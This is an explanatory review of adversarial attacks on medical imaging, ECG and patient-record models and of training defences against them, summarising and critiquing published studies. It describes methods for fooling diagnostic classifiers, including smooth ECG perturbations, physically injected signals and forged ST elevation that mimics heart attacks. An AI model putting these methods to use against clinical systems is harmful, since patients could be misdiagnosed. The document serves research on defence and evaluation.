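Searching for adversarial bias fields instead of using random ones added 0.016, and replacing adversarial noise with an adversarial bias field added 0.012. These small gains suggest that the search and the realistic formula each helped.

The experiment is weaker evidence that the training protects against bias fields, because standard software had already corrected all the scans for them. The network did better on images that contained little of the fault it had trained on. Chen and colleagues suggest that the varied brightness taught it to rely on shape more than texture. A developer would need to test on uncorrected scans to find out whether the training protects against a strong bias field in practice.

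### AdvChain combines four kinds of change

The same group later built AdvChain, which applies several changes to an image one after another and searches for all their settings together. It includes each of four possible changes with probability 0.5, in random order, so a typical chain has two changes.

| Change | What it imitates | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel noise | Noise in the image | Square root of the summed squared changes at most 1 |
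| Bias field | Uneven magnetic field | 30% brighter or darker |
| Affine movement | A patient moving, or different scan settings | Shift of 5% of the image width, rotation of 30°, scaling of 20% |
| Smooth deformation | Differences in anatomy due to age, disease or motion | Size of the velocity field at most 1.5 |

The noise limit is strict. Noise at the limit, spread evenly over a 192 × 192 heart image, would change each pixel by about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255. The shift limit allows shifts of up to about 10 pixels in the same image.

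The deformation uses a velocity field, which gives each point in the image a direction and a speed. The points move along this field for a fixed time, stretching the image. Because the field is smooth and the movement can be reversed, tissue can bulge or shrink but can't tear or fold over itself.

AdvChain takes its limits for noise, bias fields, rotation and shifts from the same team's earlier work and from RandAugment, a general-purpose set of random image changes. Its deformation limit comes from looking at altered images and judging which were acceptable. AdvChain acknowledges that choosing limits takes expertise. Measurements of how much bias fields vary across a hospital's own scanners, for example, would be a firmer basis. Even when each change stays within its limit, the combination may not look natural.

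Movement and deformation make it harder to compare predictions. If the search rotates a heart by 10 degrees, a perfect network's outline also rotates by 10 degrees, and a direct comparison would wrongly penalise it. AdvChain therefore reverses the movement on the predicted outline before comparing it with the original prediction. The training objective is

$$\min_\theta \; L\big(f_\theta(x),\, y\big) + \lambda\, D\Big(f_\theta(x),\; T^{-1}\big(f_\theta(T(x))\big)\Big),$$

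where $T$ is the chain with the settings that the search found, $T^{-1}$ undoes any movement or deformation, and $D$ measures the disagreement between the outlines. Unlabelled scans use only the second term. Noise and bias fields leave the heart in place, so there is nothing to undo for them.

Training for consistency can reinforce mistakes, because a network can consistently outline the wrong region. AdvChain reduced this risk by first training the network on labelled scans, then raising $\lambda$ gradually from a small value to 1 over the first 200 passes through the data.

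With one labelled and 25 unlabelled heart patients, a network trained with AdvChain reached a mean Dice of 0.586 across three heart structures, up from 0.388 before this stage of training. The best competing method, which combined VAT with strong random changes, reached 0.539. The AdvChain network would still be far from usable, since it scored only 0.406 on the right ventricle, and a network trained with labels for all 26 patients reached a mean of 0.831. With three labelled patients, AdvChain scored 0.808 and the best competing method 0.787.

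On prostate scans, AdvChain scored 0.733 with 11 labelled and 11 unlabelled patients, slightly above the 0.729 of a network trained with all 22 labelled. Its developers suggest that errors in the labels lowered the second network's score. The test set had only six patients, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

### What the search adds to random changes

AdvChain also trained networks with the same changes at random settings, which isolates the effect of the adversarial search. The table gives mean Dice scores with three labelled patients.

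| Change | Heart, random | Heart, adversarial | Prostate, random | Prostate, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise | 0.771 | 0.786 | 0.588 | 0.621 |
| Bias field | 0.786 | 0.796 | 0.609 | 0.612 |
| Affine movement | 0.770 | 0.789 | 0.627 | 0.629 |
| Smooth deformation | 0.784 | 0.801 | 0.610 | 0.641 |
| Chain | 0.780 | 0.808 | 0.627 | 0.649 |

The adversarial version did better in all ten comparisons, though some of the gains on the prostate are too small to mean much. Before any of this training, the networks scored 0.749 on the heart and 0.549 on the prostate. The adversarial search accounted for about half of AdvChain's total improvement on the heart, but only about a fifth on the prostate. The random chain achieved the rest through random variety and the unlabelled scans, both of which a developer can use without adversarial search.

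The benefit of chaining is less clear. On the heart, a random chain did slightly worse than random bias fields alone. The best limit on the length of the adversarial chain was one change per image for the heart and two for the prostate. A developer with little time could probably start with adversarial deformation, which was the best single change on both organs.

These scores measure accuracy on ordinary scans, so they are evidence that the training helps networks learn from few labels. They don't show how well the networks would resist an attacker.

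### Searching for hard lung nodules

A lung nodule can be solid, hazy or irregular, and a 4 × 4 grid can't describe it. Liu, Setio and colleagues (2020), in *No Surprises*, trained a generator on nodules cut out of real CT scans. It turns a list of numbers, called a latent code, into a three-dimensional nodule. Random codes mostly produce typical nodules, which a good detector already recognises, so Liu and colleagues searched for codes that produce difficult ones:

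$$\max_{\lVert \delta \rVert \le 0.15} \; L\big(f_\theta(G(z + \delta) \oplus x),\ \text{nodule}\big).$$

Here $z$ is a random latent code, $G$ is the generator, and $\oplus$ pastes the generated nodule into $x$, a nodule-free patch of a real lung scan. PGD changes the code in 20 steps to lower the detector's confidence, and the limit of 0.15 keeps the resulting nodule close to the original.

The picture still shows a nodule after the search, so the label "nodule" stays correct, whereas inserting a tumour into a scan makes the scan's original label wrong.

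The detector has two stages: the first marks many candidates, and the second removes false alarms. Liu and colleagues attacked and retrained only the second stage. They tested it on 174 difficult scans from a private collection and 272 scans from a US lung cancer screening trial. The first two columns of results show average sensitivity, in per cent, over seven false-alarm rates, from one per eight scans to eight per scan. The last column shows sensitivity at the lowest of these rates.

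| Added to the training data | Private scans | Screening scans | Screening scans, one false alarm per eight scans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 88.9 | 83.6 | 53.7 |
| Random synthetic nodules | 90.8 | 85.8 | 66.0 |
| Searched synthetic nodules | 91.2 | 87.9 | 74.4 |
| Random scanner-like noise | 92.0 | 86.3 | 65.0 |

On the screening scans, the search added about as much average sensitivity as the random synthetic nodules had added. At the strictest rate, the detector trained with the search found about 11 more of the 131 nodules than the one trained with random nodules. On the private scans, the search added only 0.5 points, and simple random noise did better. The 95% intervals on the screening scans are also wide, running from 77% to 93% for random nodules and from 81% to 94% for searched ones. The search looks promising, but these results don't establish that it works better than random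 changes, which take less computation.

During the generator's training, a GAN discriminator assessed whether its nodules looked real. Three radiologists marked the real nodules in the test scans, but Liu and colleagues don't describe any radiologist review of the synthetic ones. They say a person can still recognise some of these as artificial. The nodules found by the search tended to be small and round with a hazy part, a type that is rare in the training data. The generator couldn't produce nodules with spiky edges, which can be a sign of cancer, so the search never tested the detector on those.

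Liu and colleagues used synthetic nodules for both training and testing. After retraining, the detector's average confidence on searched nodules rose from 0.53 to 0.88. They generated the training nodules once, by attacking the original detector, so the method has the same weakness as any stored set. They acknowledge that the same techniques can still find attacks on the retrained detector.

### Small features that vanish in MRI reconstruction

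An MRI scan is faster if the scanner records only part of the raw data and a network reconstructs the full image, but the network may smooth away a small lesion. In *Adversarial Robust Training of Deep Learning MRI Reconstruction Models*, Calivá, Cheng and colleagues (2020) searched for small marks that disappear in this way, which they call false negative adversarial features (FNAF).

Researchers added a mark of 10 connected pixels to a complete knee image, then removed part of the raw data to simulate a faster scan. The correct reconstruction therefore includes the mark. For each image, they tried 11 random shapes at random positions and kept the one that the network reconstructed worst. They found that the mark had left a trace in the remaining data in more than 99% of cases, so the network was usually discarding information it had received.

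Errors in and around the mark carried extra weight during training. The table shows the percentage of these attacks in which the mark was lost. The I-RIM network won a public competition for this type of knee reconstruction.

| Network and speed-up | Before adversarial training | After adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| U-Net, 4 times faster | 88.9 | 3.4 |
| U-Net, 8 times faster | 93.0 | 13.4 |
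| I-RIM, 4 times faster | 10.6 | 0.01 |
| I-RIM, 8 times faster | 91.0 | 2.9 |

Overall image quality hardly changed with this improvement. Because the marks were artificial, Calivá and colleagues also checked whether the training preserved real lesions. A radiologist drew boxes around damaged cartilage, bone marrow lesions and other abnormalities. Within those boxes, the training slightly reduced U-Net's reconstruction error at the 8-fold speed-up but not at the 4-fold one, while I-RIM's error fell slightly at 4-fold but not at 8-fold.

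A separate classifier then looked for abnormalities in small patches of the reconstructed images. Calivá and colleagues report a 4.8% reduction in missed features, which seems to be a relative figure. On the smaller patches from U-Net at the 4-fold speed-up, the share of abnormal patches the classifier missed fell from 10.3% to 9.8%, which was not a statistically significant difference. The radiologist who compared the images saw only slight improvements, and Calivá and colleagues say a proper assessment needs several readers.

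They then trained the networks with extra weight on the real, boxed lesions, which gave the clearest evidence that realism matters. For U-Net at the 8-fold speed-up, the classifier's sensitivity on larger patches was 60.1% after ordinary training, 62.0% after training on artificial marks and 67.9% after training on real lesions. Some of that gain came from flagging more patches overall, since specificity fell from 88.6% to 84.8%. Training on real lesions did not protect against the artificial marks, which suggests the two differ too much for training on one to help with the other.

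### Generated changes to mammograms

Zhou and colleagues used GANs to insert cancerous tissue into mammograms without cancer and to remove it from mammograms with cancer. The images came from 1,284 women. A cancer classifier had labeled 363 test images correctly, but its output flipped on the altered versions of 251 of them (69.1%). Removing cancer flipped the output in 42 of 44 cases, and inserting it did so in 209 of 319.

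Like Mirsky and colleagues' tampered CT scans, these images are not adversarial examples in the strict sense. The classifier mostly read them correctly. Its AUC was 0.82 on real images and 0.94 on the altered ones, where Zhou and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it matched what the GAN had tried to show.

Five radiologists checked the realism of 436 images, half of them fake, but made no diagnosis. Each radiologist caught between 29% and 71% of the fakes. Reed Smith gives this range as their accuracy, but their overall accuracy, counting real images too, was 53% to 82%. Experience didn't clearly help, since the radiologist with 14 years of experience caught 29% of the fakes and the one with 7 years caught 71%.

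Zhou and colleagues then showed the radiologists 100 pairs of real and fake images with the differences marked, and tested them on new images. Two of the five caught clearly more fakes, one improving from 51% to 65% and the other from 35% to 51%. The first also became more suspicious of real images, and recognised only 49% of them as real, down from 65%. The least experienced radiologist caught fewer fakes, dropping from 44% to 27%. A short lesson of this kind is therefore not a dependable defence.

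This study used the fakes only for testing. Degan Hao and Shandong Wu, from the same university, trained a classifier on such images and presented the results at a 2023 radiology congress. Carey, in *New AI training strategies stiffen defense against adversarial attacks*, reports that the classifier reached an AUC of 0.999, which the researchers recognised as a false success. They call the problem label leakage. A likely cause is that one generator makes all the cancerous-looking images and another makes all the healthy-looking ones. If each leaves its own faint traces, the classifier can learn to recognise the generator instead of the disease.

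Their remedy, label-independent data augmentation (LIDA), is meant to make the classifier use real signs of disease. According to Carey, it improved performance on generated images without lowering it on ordinary ones. Developers who train on generated scans can check for leakage by testing the classifier on scans from a different generator, which would leave different traces.

The Pittsburgh group has a separate method for pixel noise. In *Adversarially Robust Feature Learning for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, Hao, Arefan and colleagues (2024) trained on both clean and PGD-altered mammograms. They added a term to the training objective that was meant to reward features that correlate with the correct label. As published, the term takes the absolute value of the product of a feature and a label of +1 or −1. This removes the label's effect, so the term rewards any feature with a large positive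 or negative value.

The researchers trained with a budget of 0.01 but tested with a budget of 0.0001, because they expect the changes in a real attack to be invisible. The smaller budget makes the noise fainter but no more like anything a mammography machine produces. Good results against attacks a hundred times weaker than those used in training are weak evidence of how the model would handle stronger ones.

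### Speckle and frequency attacks on thyroid ultrasound

Ultrasound images have a natural grain called speckle, which could hide an attack. In *Adversarial robustness of deep learning-based thyroid nodule segmentation in ultrasound*, Dietrich and McShannon (2026) tested two attacks on a U-Net that outlines thyroid nodules. The first adds artificial speckle, concentrated near the predicted outline. The second uses a Fourier transform to separate the image into patterns of different sizes and disturbs the medium-sized ones, which carry much of the tissue's texture.

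The speckle and frequency attacks were both black-box attacks. For each of 31 test images, the attacker tried up to 500 versions and kept the most damaging. Speckle lowered the mean Dice score from 0.76 to 0.47, and the frequency attack lowered it to 0.65. To choose the most damaging version, the attacker compared the network's outline with the one radiologists drew. A real attacker would rarely have the radiologists' outline, so Dietrich and McShannon describe the experiment as a stress test.

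A standard attack that changes single pixels lowered the score by only 0.01 with the same number of attempts. This comparison favors the ultrasound attacks, because the single-pixel attack can alter fewer than 1% of the pixels in a 256 × 256 image in 500 attempts. A comparison with random speckle of the same strength would be better, because it would show how much of the drop in score came from the search.

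Dietrich and McShannon checked realism with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which equals 1 for identical images. The speckle attack scored 0.94 and the frequency attack 0.82. No radiologist or sonographer judged the images. The speckle attack changed some pixels by about 27% of the brightness range (69 of 255 levels), so a high SSIM doesn't guarantee that an expert would miss the change.

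They also tried three defences that need no retraining. A simple blur and noise filter worked best against speckle, raising the score from 0.47 to 0.57 with almost no loss on unaltered images. None of the three helped significantly against the frequency attack, though the test set was too small to detect a modest benefit. The attacks were not designed to get past these defences, so an attacker who planned for them might do more damage.

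Dietrich and McShannon used the altered images only for testing, but they suggest adding both kinds of change to training. A fair trial would be to train one network with random speckle and another with speckle found by search, as the MRI studies did with bias fields, and then run new attacks against both.

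## How are ECG models trained against realistic adversarial signals?

Noise that is hard to see in a scan can be obvious on an ECG, because it changes the height of a line rather than the shade of pixels, and people quickly notice when a line turns jagged. Researchers therefore look for smooth changes to the voltages, or alter a compressed representation of the ECG and convert it back into a signal.

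A normal heartbeat has a small P wave, a tall and narrow QRS complex, and a rounded T wave. A watch usually records one lead, which is one electrical view of the heart, and a standard hospital ECG records 12.

### Smoothing the attack

Because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient, it can move neighbouring voltage readings in opposite directions, and after enough steps many of them reach the upper or lower limit of the budget. The perturbation then jumps between two levels like a square wave, which a heart doesn't produce. Han, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms*, removed these jumps by averaging each value of the perturbation with its neighbours:

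$$\hat{x}_t = x_t + \sum_{j=-9}^{9} w_j\,\theta_{t+j}.$$

Here $t$ is the position of a reading in the ECG, $\theta$ is the list of values the attacker adjusts, and $w_j$ is the weight given to the value $j$ places away. The weights come from Gaussian kernels, which are sets of weights that follow a bell curve and add up to 1. Within a kernel, the weight $j$ places from the centre is proportional to $\exp(-j^2/2\sigma^2)$. Han and colleagues averaged five kernels to get $w_j$, with widths of 5, 7, 11, 15 and 19 readings and $\sigma$ of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 10. At 300 readings per second, the widest kernel covers about 63 milliseconds.

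The narrowest kernel has weights of about 0.05, 0.24, 0.40, 0.24 and 0.05. It shrinks a perturbation that alternates between +10 and −10 to about 0.2, but leaves a long run of +10 unchanged. Smoothing a finished PGD attack could erase much of it, so Han and colleagues put the smoothing inside the search, where PGD adjusts $\theta$ according to its effect after smoothing. They called the result a smooth adversarial perturbation (SAP). They ran 20 steps of ordinary PGD for a starting point, then 40 steps on $\theta$, with a budget of 10 units. The smoothed perturbation stays within this budget because an average of values between −10 and 10 is also between −10 and 10.

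The attack targeted a 13-layer network that sorts single-lead recordings into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, another rhythm or noise. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that raises the risk of stroke, so the attack was designed to make the network call it normal. The data came from the 2017 PhysioNet challenge's public collection of 8,528 recordings. The network was 88% accurate before the attack, and the smooth attack changed 74% of its correct diagnoses.

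Two clinicians, one of them a specialist in the heart's electrical system, then compared original and altered ECGs. On average, they identified the altered ECG in 95% of 100 pairs made with ordinary PGD and 62% of 100 pairs made with the smooth attack. Guessing would give 50%, so Han and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call the smooth examples indistinguishable from real ones. In a separate test of 250 pairs, the clinicians judged that an average of 246.5 pairs showed the same diagnosis, so the attack had rarely changed the correct answer.

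Han and colleagues added random noise to one adversarial ECG and smoothed the result. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the network misclassified every version. An attacker therefore doesn't need to reproduce a perturbation exactly, which matters if the signal has to pass through real equipment.

### Measuring smoothness

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *ECGadv*, made smoothness part of what the attacker optimises. Their measure is the variance of the differences between neighbouring values of the perturbation:

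$$d_{\text{smooth}}(\delta) = \mathrm{Var}(\delta_i - \delta_{i-1}).$$

A perturbation that alternates between +1 and −1 has differences of −2 and +2, so it scores about 4. A constant shift and a steady slope both score 0, because the differences within each are all equal. The attack searches for the smoothest perturbation that makes the model give the answer the attacker chose. It succeeded in 99.9% of attempts against another network trained on the PhysioNet recordings.

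People without medical training compared two altered versions of the same ECG, one smooth and one that minimised the sum of squared changes, and chose the one closer to the original. In 81% of comparisons, most of them chose the smooth version. Three cardiologists also diagnosed 48 shuffled traces, 12 original and 36 altered. They gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, including the traces made without the smoothness measure.

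Smoothing the perturbations made the ECGs look more natural, but the cardiologists could reach the right diagnosis without it. They judged the rhythm from the spacing of the tall peaks, while most of the changes fell in the valleys between them, and they took the irregularities for instrument noise. That reasoning applies to rhythm disorders, but a heart attack can show up as a change in the height of the line between the QRS complex and the T wave, which a smooth perturbation could imitate.

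### Getting an attack through the equipment

An attacker who edits a stored ECG file can fit a perturbation to that recording, but one who injects an electrical signal during the recording can't see the whole ECG in advance, doesn't know exactly when the device will start, and has to get past its filters. Chen and colleagues built these limits into their search for perturbations. They removed the frequencies that ECG devices commonly filter out, below 0.05 Hz and at the mains frequency of 50 or 60 Hz, and optimised the average result over random time shifts.

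Each perturbation came from one recording. It was filtered and added to 100 other recordings with the same rhythm, at 200 random time shifts. Average success ranged from 97% to 100%, depending on the original rhythm and the target diagnosis. But these perturbations lasted the full 30 seconds, and shorter ones were much less effective in most cases. The experiments were done entirely in software.

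In *Application of Adversarial Examples to Physical ECG Signals*, Ono, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) built hardware for the attack. They created "adversarial beats", which are perturbations shorter than a heartbeat, designed to work on any type of beat and at any position within it. The system they targeted first detected individual heartbeats and then classified each one. A large perturbation could look like an extra heartbeat and disrupt detection, so they kept the amplitude as low as they could.

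In simulation, the perturbations made the classifier falsely detect a premature beat from the heart's upper chambers 65.4% of the time and one from the lower chambers 56.2% of the time. Ono and colleagues then recorded a healthy volunteer through a chest electrode and used inexpensive equipment to mix the perturbations into the signal. They injected 40 perturbations during each two-minute recording, which on average caused about five extra false detections of premature upper-chamber beats or three of premature lower-chamber beats, a success rate of roughly 8% to 12%. Without an attack, the classifier already falsely detected about 12 premature upper-chamber beats per recording.

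The attacker also needed the model's weights and access to the device. Ono and colleagues acknowledge that a specialist who looked at the trace would become suspicious, so the attack, though physically possible, works only where nobody checks the ECG. The equipment's limits still help developers define the feasible set. If a device removes a frequency before the model receives the signal, training against noise at that frequency is wasted effort.

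### Altering a compressed ECG

None of these three studies trained a model on its adversarial ECGs. Yang, Peracchio and colleagues (2025) did, using children's ECGs, in *Robust AI-ECG for Predicting Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction*. Their model screens for weak pumping by the left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber. The main task was to find children whose ejection fraction, the share of blood the ventricle pushes out with each beat, was 40% or less.

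The method is called on-manifold generation. The manifold is the small region of possible signals that look like real ECGs. Most random lists of voltages lie far outside it. An autoencoder learns this region from examples. Its encoder compresses an ECG into a list of numbers called a code, and its decoder turns a code back into an ECG. The attacker changes the code:

$$\max_{\delta}\; L\Big(f_\theta\big(\mathrm{Dec}(\mathrm{Enc}(x) + \delta)\big),\, y\Big).$$

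Each round of training works as follows:

1. Measure how uncertain the model is about each training ECG, and keep the most uncertain 30%.
2. Encode these ECGs.
3. Use 20 steps of PGD to change their codes in the direction that raises the model's loss.
4. Decode the altered codes into ECGs and train on them with the original labels.

The measure of uncertainty is entropy, $-\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$, where $p_c$ is the probability that the model gives to answer $c$. For a yes-or-no question, entropy is 0.69 if the model gives each answer a probability of 50%, and 0.13 if it gives one answer 97%. The selection changes as the model learns, so training continues to focus on the cases that are currently borderline.

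The full published formula has another term meant to keep the altered ECG similar to the original, but its sign is wrong, so it rewards ECGs that are less alike. The stated limit on each change to the code is 0.5, but 20 steps of 0.001 can move a value by only 0.02 from its starting point. These small steps probably kept the altered ECGs close to the originals despite the wrong sign. Even if the decoder produces realistic ECGs, the diagnosis may change, and Yang and colleagues don't report asking a cardiologist to check the altered ECGs.

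To imitate a smaller hospital, Yang and colleagues trained models on a random 10% of a training set of 124,265 ECGs from one US children's hospital. They tested on 54,230 ECGs from the full test set. Ordinary training gave an AUC of 0.94 with all the data and 0.88 with 10%. Adversarial training on the 10% brought the AUC to within 0.03 of the full-data model's. With all the data, adversarial training made little difference.

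The gain was larger for children with pacemakers, whose ECGs look unusual because the device triggers the heartbeat. These children accounted for only about 2% of the ECGs. The table gives the AUC for this group after training on 10% of the data.

| Training | Ejection fraction 50% or less | 40% or less | 30% or less |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Altered voltages, uncertain cases | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.63 |
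| Altered codes, all cases | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| Altered codes, uncertain cases | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Altering the voltages directly produced about half or more of the total gain, and altering the codes added the rest. This is some evidence that realistic changes are better for training, but the 95% intervals for the three adversarial methods overlap or touch. The best model was only moderately accurate for these children.

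Yang and colleagues describe their model as robust, but they never attacked it after training. They showed only that it improves diagnosis when data are scarce. It is also unclear how much of that gain came from the adversarial search, because they compared it with added noise but not with random changes to the autoencoder's codes. They also don't state how many ECGs they used to train the autoencoder. If they used the full set, a small hospital couldn't reproduce the result with its own data alone.

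### Defences against smooth attacks

Jia and Liao (2025), in *CPR*, compared six models under the smooth attack, using an 18-layer network and PTB-XL, a large public collection of 12-lead ECGs. The F1 score in the table combines the share of a model's positive findings that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. A perfect model scores 1.

| Defence | F1, unaltered | F1, smooth attack | AUC, smooth attack |
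|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.796 | 0.532 | 0.687 |
| Median filter | 0.796 | 0.541 | 0.695 |
| CardioDefense (removes noise) | 0.801 | 0.384 | 0.629 |
| Randomised smoothing | 0.802 | 0.632 | 0.764 |
| CPR | 0.793 | 0.632 | 0.774 |
| Adversarial training on the smooth attack | 0.795 | 0.712 | 0.856 |

The median filter made almost no difference, and CardioDefense did worse than no defence. Jia and Liao explain that a noise remover leaves smooth changes in place, but that would only account for a lack of benefit, not for why CardioDefense made results worse.

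Randomised smoothing smooths the model's answers, not the ECG. The software makes many copies of an ECG, adds different random noise to each, and returns the answer that the model gives most often. A small change to the input can shift the votes only slightly. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) turns this into a mathematical guarantee. If the noise has standard deviation $\sigma$ and the two leading answers get shares $p_A$ and $p_B$ of the votes, no perturbation smaller than

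$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

can change the answer. $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into the matching point on a standard bell curve. In practice, the software estimates the shares from a sample of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability instead of certainty.

The guarantee covers perturbations up to a total size of $R$, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the votes split 99% to 1%, $R$ is about 1.16. A ten-second ECG with 12 leads and 100 readings per second has 12,000 values, so if a perturbation changes every value equally, the guarantee covers changes of only up to about 0.01 per value. The 0.632 in the table is a score under one attack and does not measure how many diagnoses have a guarantee. Randomised smoothing also makes every diagnosis slower, because the model has to process many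 copies of the ECG, and Jia and Liao consider it impractical for real-time monitoring.

Their own method, CPR, needs only one pass through the network. It uses a mask marking the P wave, QRS complex and T wave to train the network to separate them from the background. Its F1 score matched that of randomised smoothing. Their mathematical argument covers only perturbations outside the marked waves, but a smooth attack can also change the waves themselves.

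Adversarial training did best by a clear margin. It recovered about two thirds of the F1 lost to the attack, and its score on unaltered ECGs fell by only 0.001, well within the variation between runs. Jia and Liao call this model an "oracle" without explaining the term, which researchers use for a model that has information it wouldn't have in practice. They trained it on the same kind of attack they used in the test, as if the developer had known the attacker's method in advance. Its F1 of 0.712 is therefore best read as a target for defences that lack this knowledge.

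The attack may also have been fairly weak. The undefended model kept an AUC of 0.687, whereas strong attacks with full knowledge of a model usually push the AUC below chance. An attack on randomised smoothing has to account for the random noise, and Jia and Liao don't say whether theirs did.

### Training on ordinary noise instead

A developer may not have to know about the smooth attack in advance. With the same budget, the perturbations available to ordinary PGD include all the smooth ones, so a model that resisted every perturbation within the budget would also resist those. But it would also have to resist jagged signals that no heart produces, which could reduce accuracy on unaltered ECGs more than resisting only smooth perturbations would.

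In *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, Wiedeman and Wang (2024) trained groups of three networks on ordinary PGD noise and tested them on smooth attacks. For the single-lead PhysioNet recordings, they trained with a budget of 10. Under a smooth attack with a budget of 50, adversarial training raised accuracy from 3.3% to 59.2%. Accuracy on unaltered ECGs fell only slightly, from 83.8% to 83.4%.

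The result was much worse on 12-lead ECGs from CPSC 2018, a Chinese competition, where accuracy on unaltered ECGs fell from 80.3% to 58.4%. Wiedeman and Wang suspect that their networks were too small for 12-lead signals. Lack of data may also have contributed. *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) used only 5,905 training recordings from the same collection and suggests that more labelled heartbeats would improve robustness. The gain under smooth attack on these ECGs is uncertain because the adversarially trained model's published accuracies under PGD and smooth attacks are identical at all four strengths, which looks like a copying error.

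Jia and Liao's model lost almost no clean performance on 12-lead ECGs after training on smooth attacks. That fits the idea that defending against a narrower, more realistic set of attacks sacrifices less clean performance, but the two studies used different data, networks and budgets. Training the same network on both kinds of attack would test this more fairly.

Wiedeman and Wang prefer a method without adversarial training, which gives some networks in a group only certain frequencies of the ECG and discourages the networks from learning the same features. Under a smooth attack of the same strength, this group diagnosed only 3.9% of the single-lead ECGs correctly, but it was much better than an ordinary group at flagging diagnoses that might be wrong. A hospital could send the flagged ECGs to a clinician.

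Some tests with smooth attacks are too weak to be informative. Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification*, trained a redesigned network with MART and attacked it on CPSC 2018. As the smooth attack's budget rose from 0 to 0.1, accuracy increased from 84.9% to 86.4%. A working attack should lower accuracy, as ordinary PGD did, to 74.7% with the same budget. On MIT-BIH, a collection of single heartbeats, the smooth attack did reduce accuracy, from 92.4% to 78.2% at its largest budget.

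### When the altered ECG shows a heart attack

The smooth attacks described so far made small changes that left the diagnosis visible. In *SCAR*, Jia and Liao (2025) deliberately changed the shape of the heartbeat. They argue that a cardiologist would dismiss faint jitter as a technical fault, so a serious attack has to look biological. Their method finds one fixed waveform that fools the model when added to almost any ECG. The waveform can change the voltage by up to 0.1 millivolts in the limb leads and chest lead V1, and up to 0.2 millivolts in chest leads V2 to V6. Its frequencies must stay below 15 Hz, and the search smooths each update over 50 milliseconds.

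These limits are 10 to 20 times the 10 microvolts that Jia and Liao give as the usual maximum for an invisible attack on an ECG. The waveform changed 82.5% of diagnoses by the network they designed it against and 58.1% of diagnoses by a different network. Although the search accepted any wrong diagnosis, 90.2% of the successful attacks produced a diagnosis of myocardial infarction (heart attack). Jia and Liao found that the waveform raised the ST segment, the part of the line between the QRS complex and the T wave.

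A raised ST segment is one of the main signs that doctors use to diagnose an infarction. The standard clinical threshold is a rise of 0.1 millivolts in two neighbouring leads, except in V2 and V3, where it is 0.15 to 0.25 millivolts depending on age and sex. The attack's limits therefore allow changes large enough to produce this sign. If the altered ECG meets the criteria, a model is correct to report a possible infarction, just as a model is correct to report a tumour inserted into a CT scan.

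It is unclear whether the altered ECGs look like infarctions. Jia and Liao state that cardiologists confirmed the changes were plausible signs of disease, but they don't report how many cardiologists took part, how many ECGs they read or what they diagnosed. A blind reading like the one in *ECGadv* would resolve this. The altered ECGs would be true adversarial examples if cardiologists still diagnosed the original condition, but the original labels would no longer be correct if they diagnosed infarctions.

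Labelling a convincing ST elevation as normal carries the same danger as labelling inserted tumours as healthy, because the model may learn to miss real heart attacks. Jia and Liao trained a model on both PGD noise and their own waveform, and they conclude that it learned to tell real disease from forgery. But they added the same waveform to every ECG, so the model may simply have learned to recognise that shape.

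This model's reported robustness against the waveform is 90.2%, and its reported accuracy on unaltered ECGs is 71.2%. The 90.2% is probably the share of answers that the waveform didn't change. It is very unlikely to be the share of correct diagnoses, because it is far above the accuracy without an attack. Neither figure shows whether the model still detects real heart attacks. Before using such a model, a developer would need to measure its sensitivity on confirmed heart attacks, both before and after the training.

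Jia and Liao also found that lowering the frequency limit to 5 Hz produced perturbed signals that they couldn't tell from the originals by eye. These may be better for training, if cardiologists confirm that the diagnosis hasn't changed. To catch a convincing forgery, a hospital would do better to repeat the ECG on a different device and test the patient's blood for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases.

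## How are models of patient records and glucose readings hardened?

An attacker can slightly alter and smooth a continuous signal like an ECG, but most of a patient record is not continuous. Developers therefore define the allowed edits to a record, search for ones that fool the model, and train the model on them. Few studies have done this with medical data. The most detailed recent work, on glucose readings and hospital records, trains a separate detector and leaves the prediction model unchanged.

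### Why pixel attacks fail on records

Image attacks rely on all pixels being the same kind of number, and on each being able to change by any small amount without affecting the others, as Eykholt, Lee and colleagues (2023) point out in *URET*. A patient record mixes ages, laboratory values, yes-or-no answers and diagnosis codes. Some values limit others. For example, a patient's lowest heart rate of the day can't exceed the highest. Visits come at irregular intervals, and many values are missing because nobody ordered the test.

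A missing value in a patient record can be informative, because doctors order some tests only when they suspect a disease. Software may store a placeholder such as zero, with a flag that marks the value as missing. If an attack changes the placeholder but not the flag, the record becomes inconsistent, because the new value is still marked as missing.

Before a record reaches the model, software turns its raw entries into model inputs by counting, averaging or looking things up, and these operations often have no usable gradient. PGD can still find a damaging set of model inputs, but there may be no patient record that would produce them.

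### Writing down what a record allows

With rules added, the attacker's search becomes

$$\max_{x'} \; L\big(f_\theta(x'),\, y\big) \quad \text{where} \quad x'_j = x_j \ \text{for } j \in F, \qquad g_k(x') \le 0 \ \text{for every } k, \qquad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon .$$

$F$ is the list of fields that the attacker can't edit. Each $g_k$ is a rule, written so that a valid record gives zero or less. For the heart rates, $g$ is the lowest rate minus the highest. The distance $d$ measures the size of the edit. For diagnosis codes, it can be the number of codes changed.

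Some fields stay fixed because of biology. In a poisoning experiment on intensive care records, Chang and colleagues changed only numbers that can vary during a stay, such as blood pressure, because a patient's sex and height should stay the same. Others stay fixed because the attacker can't reach them. Someone who intercepts a glucose sensor's signal can't necessarily change the insulin dose that the patient typed into an app.

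*Constrained Adaptive Attacks* (2023) tests ten threat models that give the attacker different capabilities, but it covers credit scoring, phishing and network traffic rather than medicine. The choice of $F$ can matter as much as the budget, because a model that is safe from a patient who can edit three fields may still fail against an employee who can edit thirty.

### Swapping codes in a patient's history

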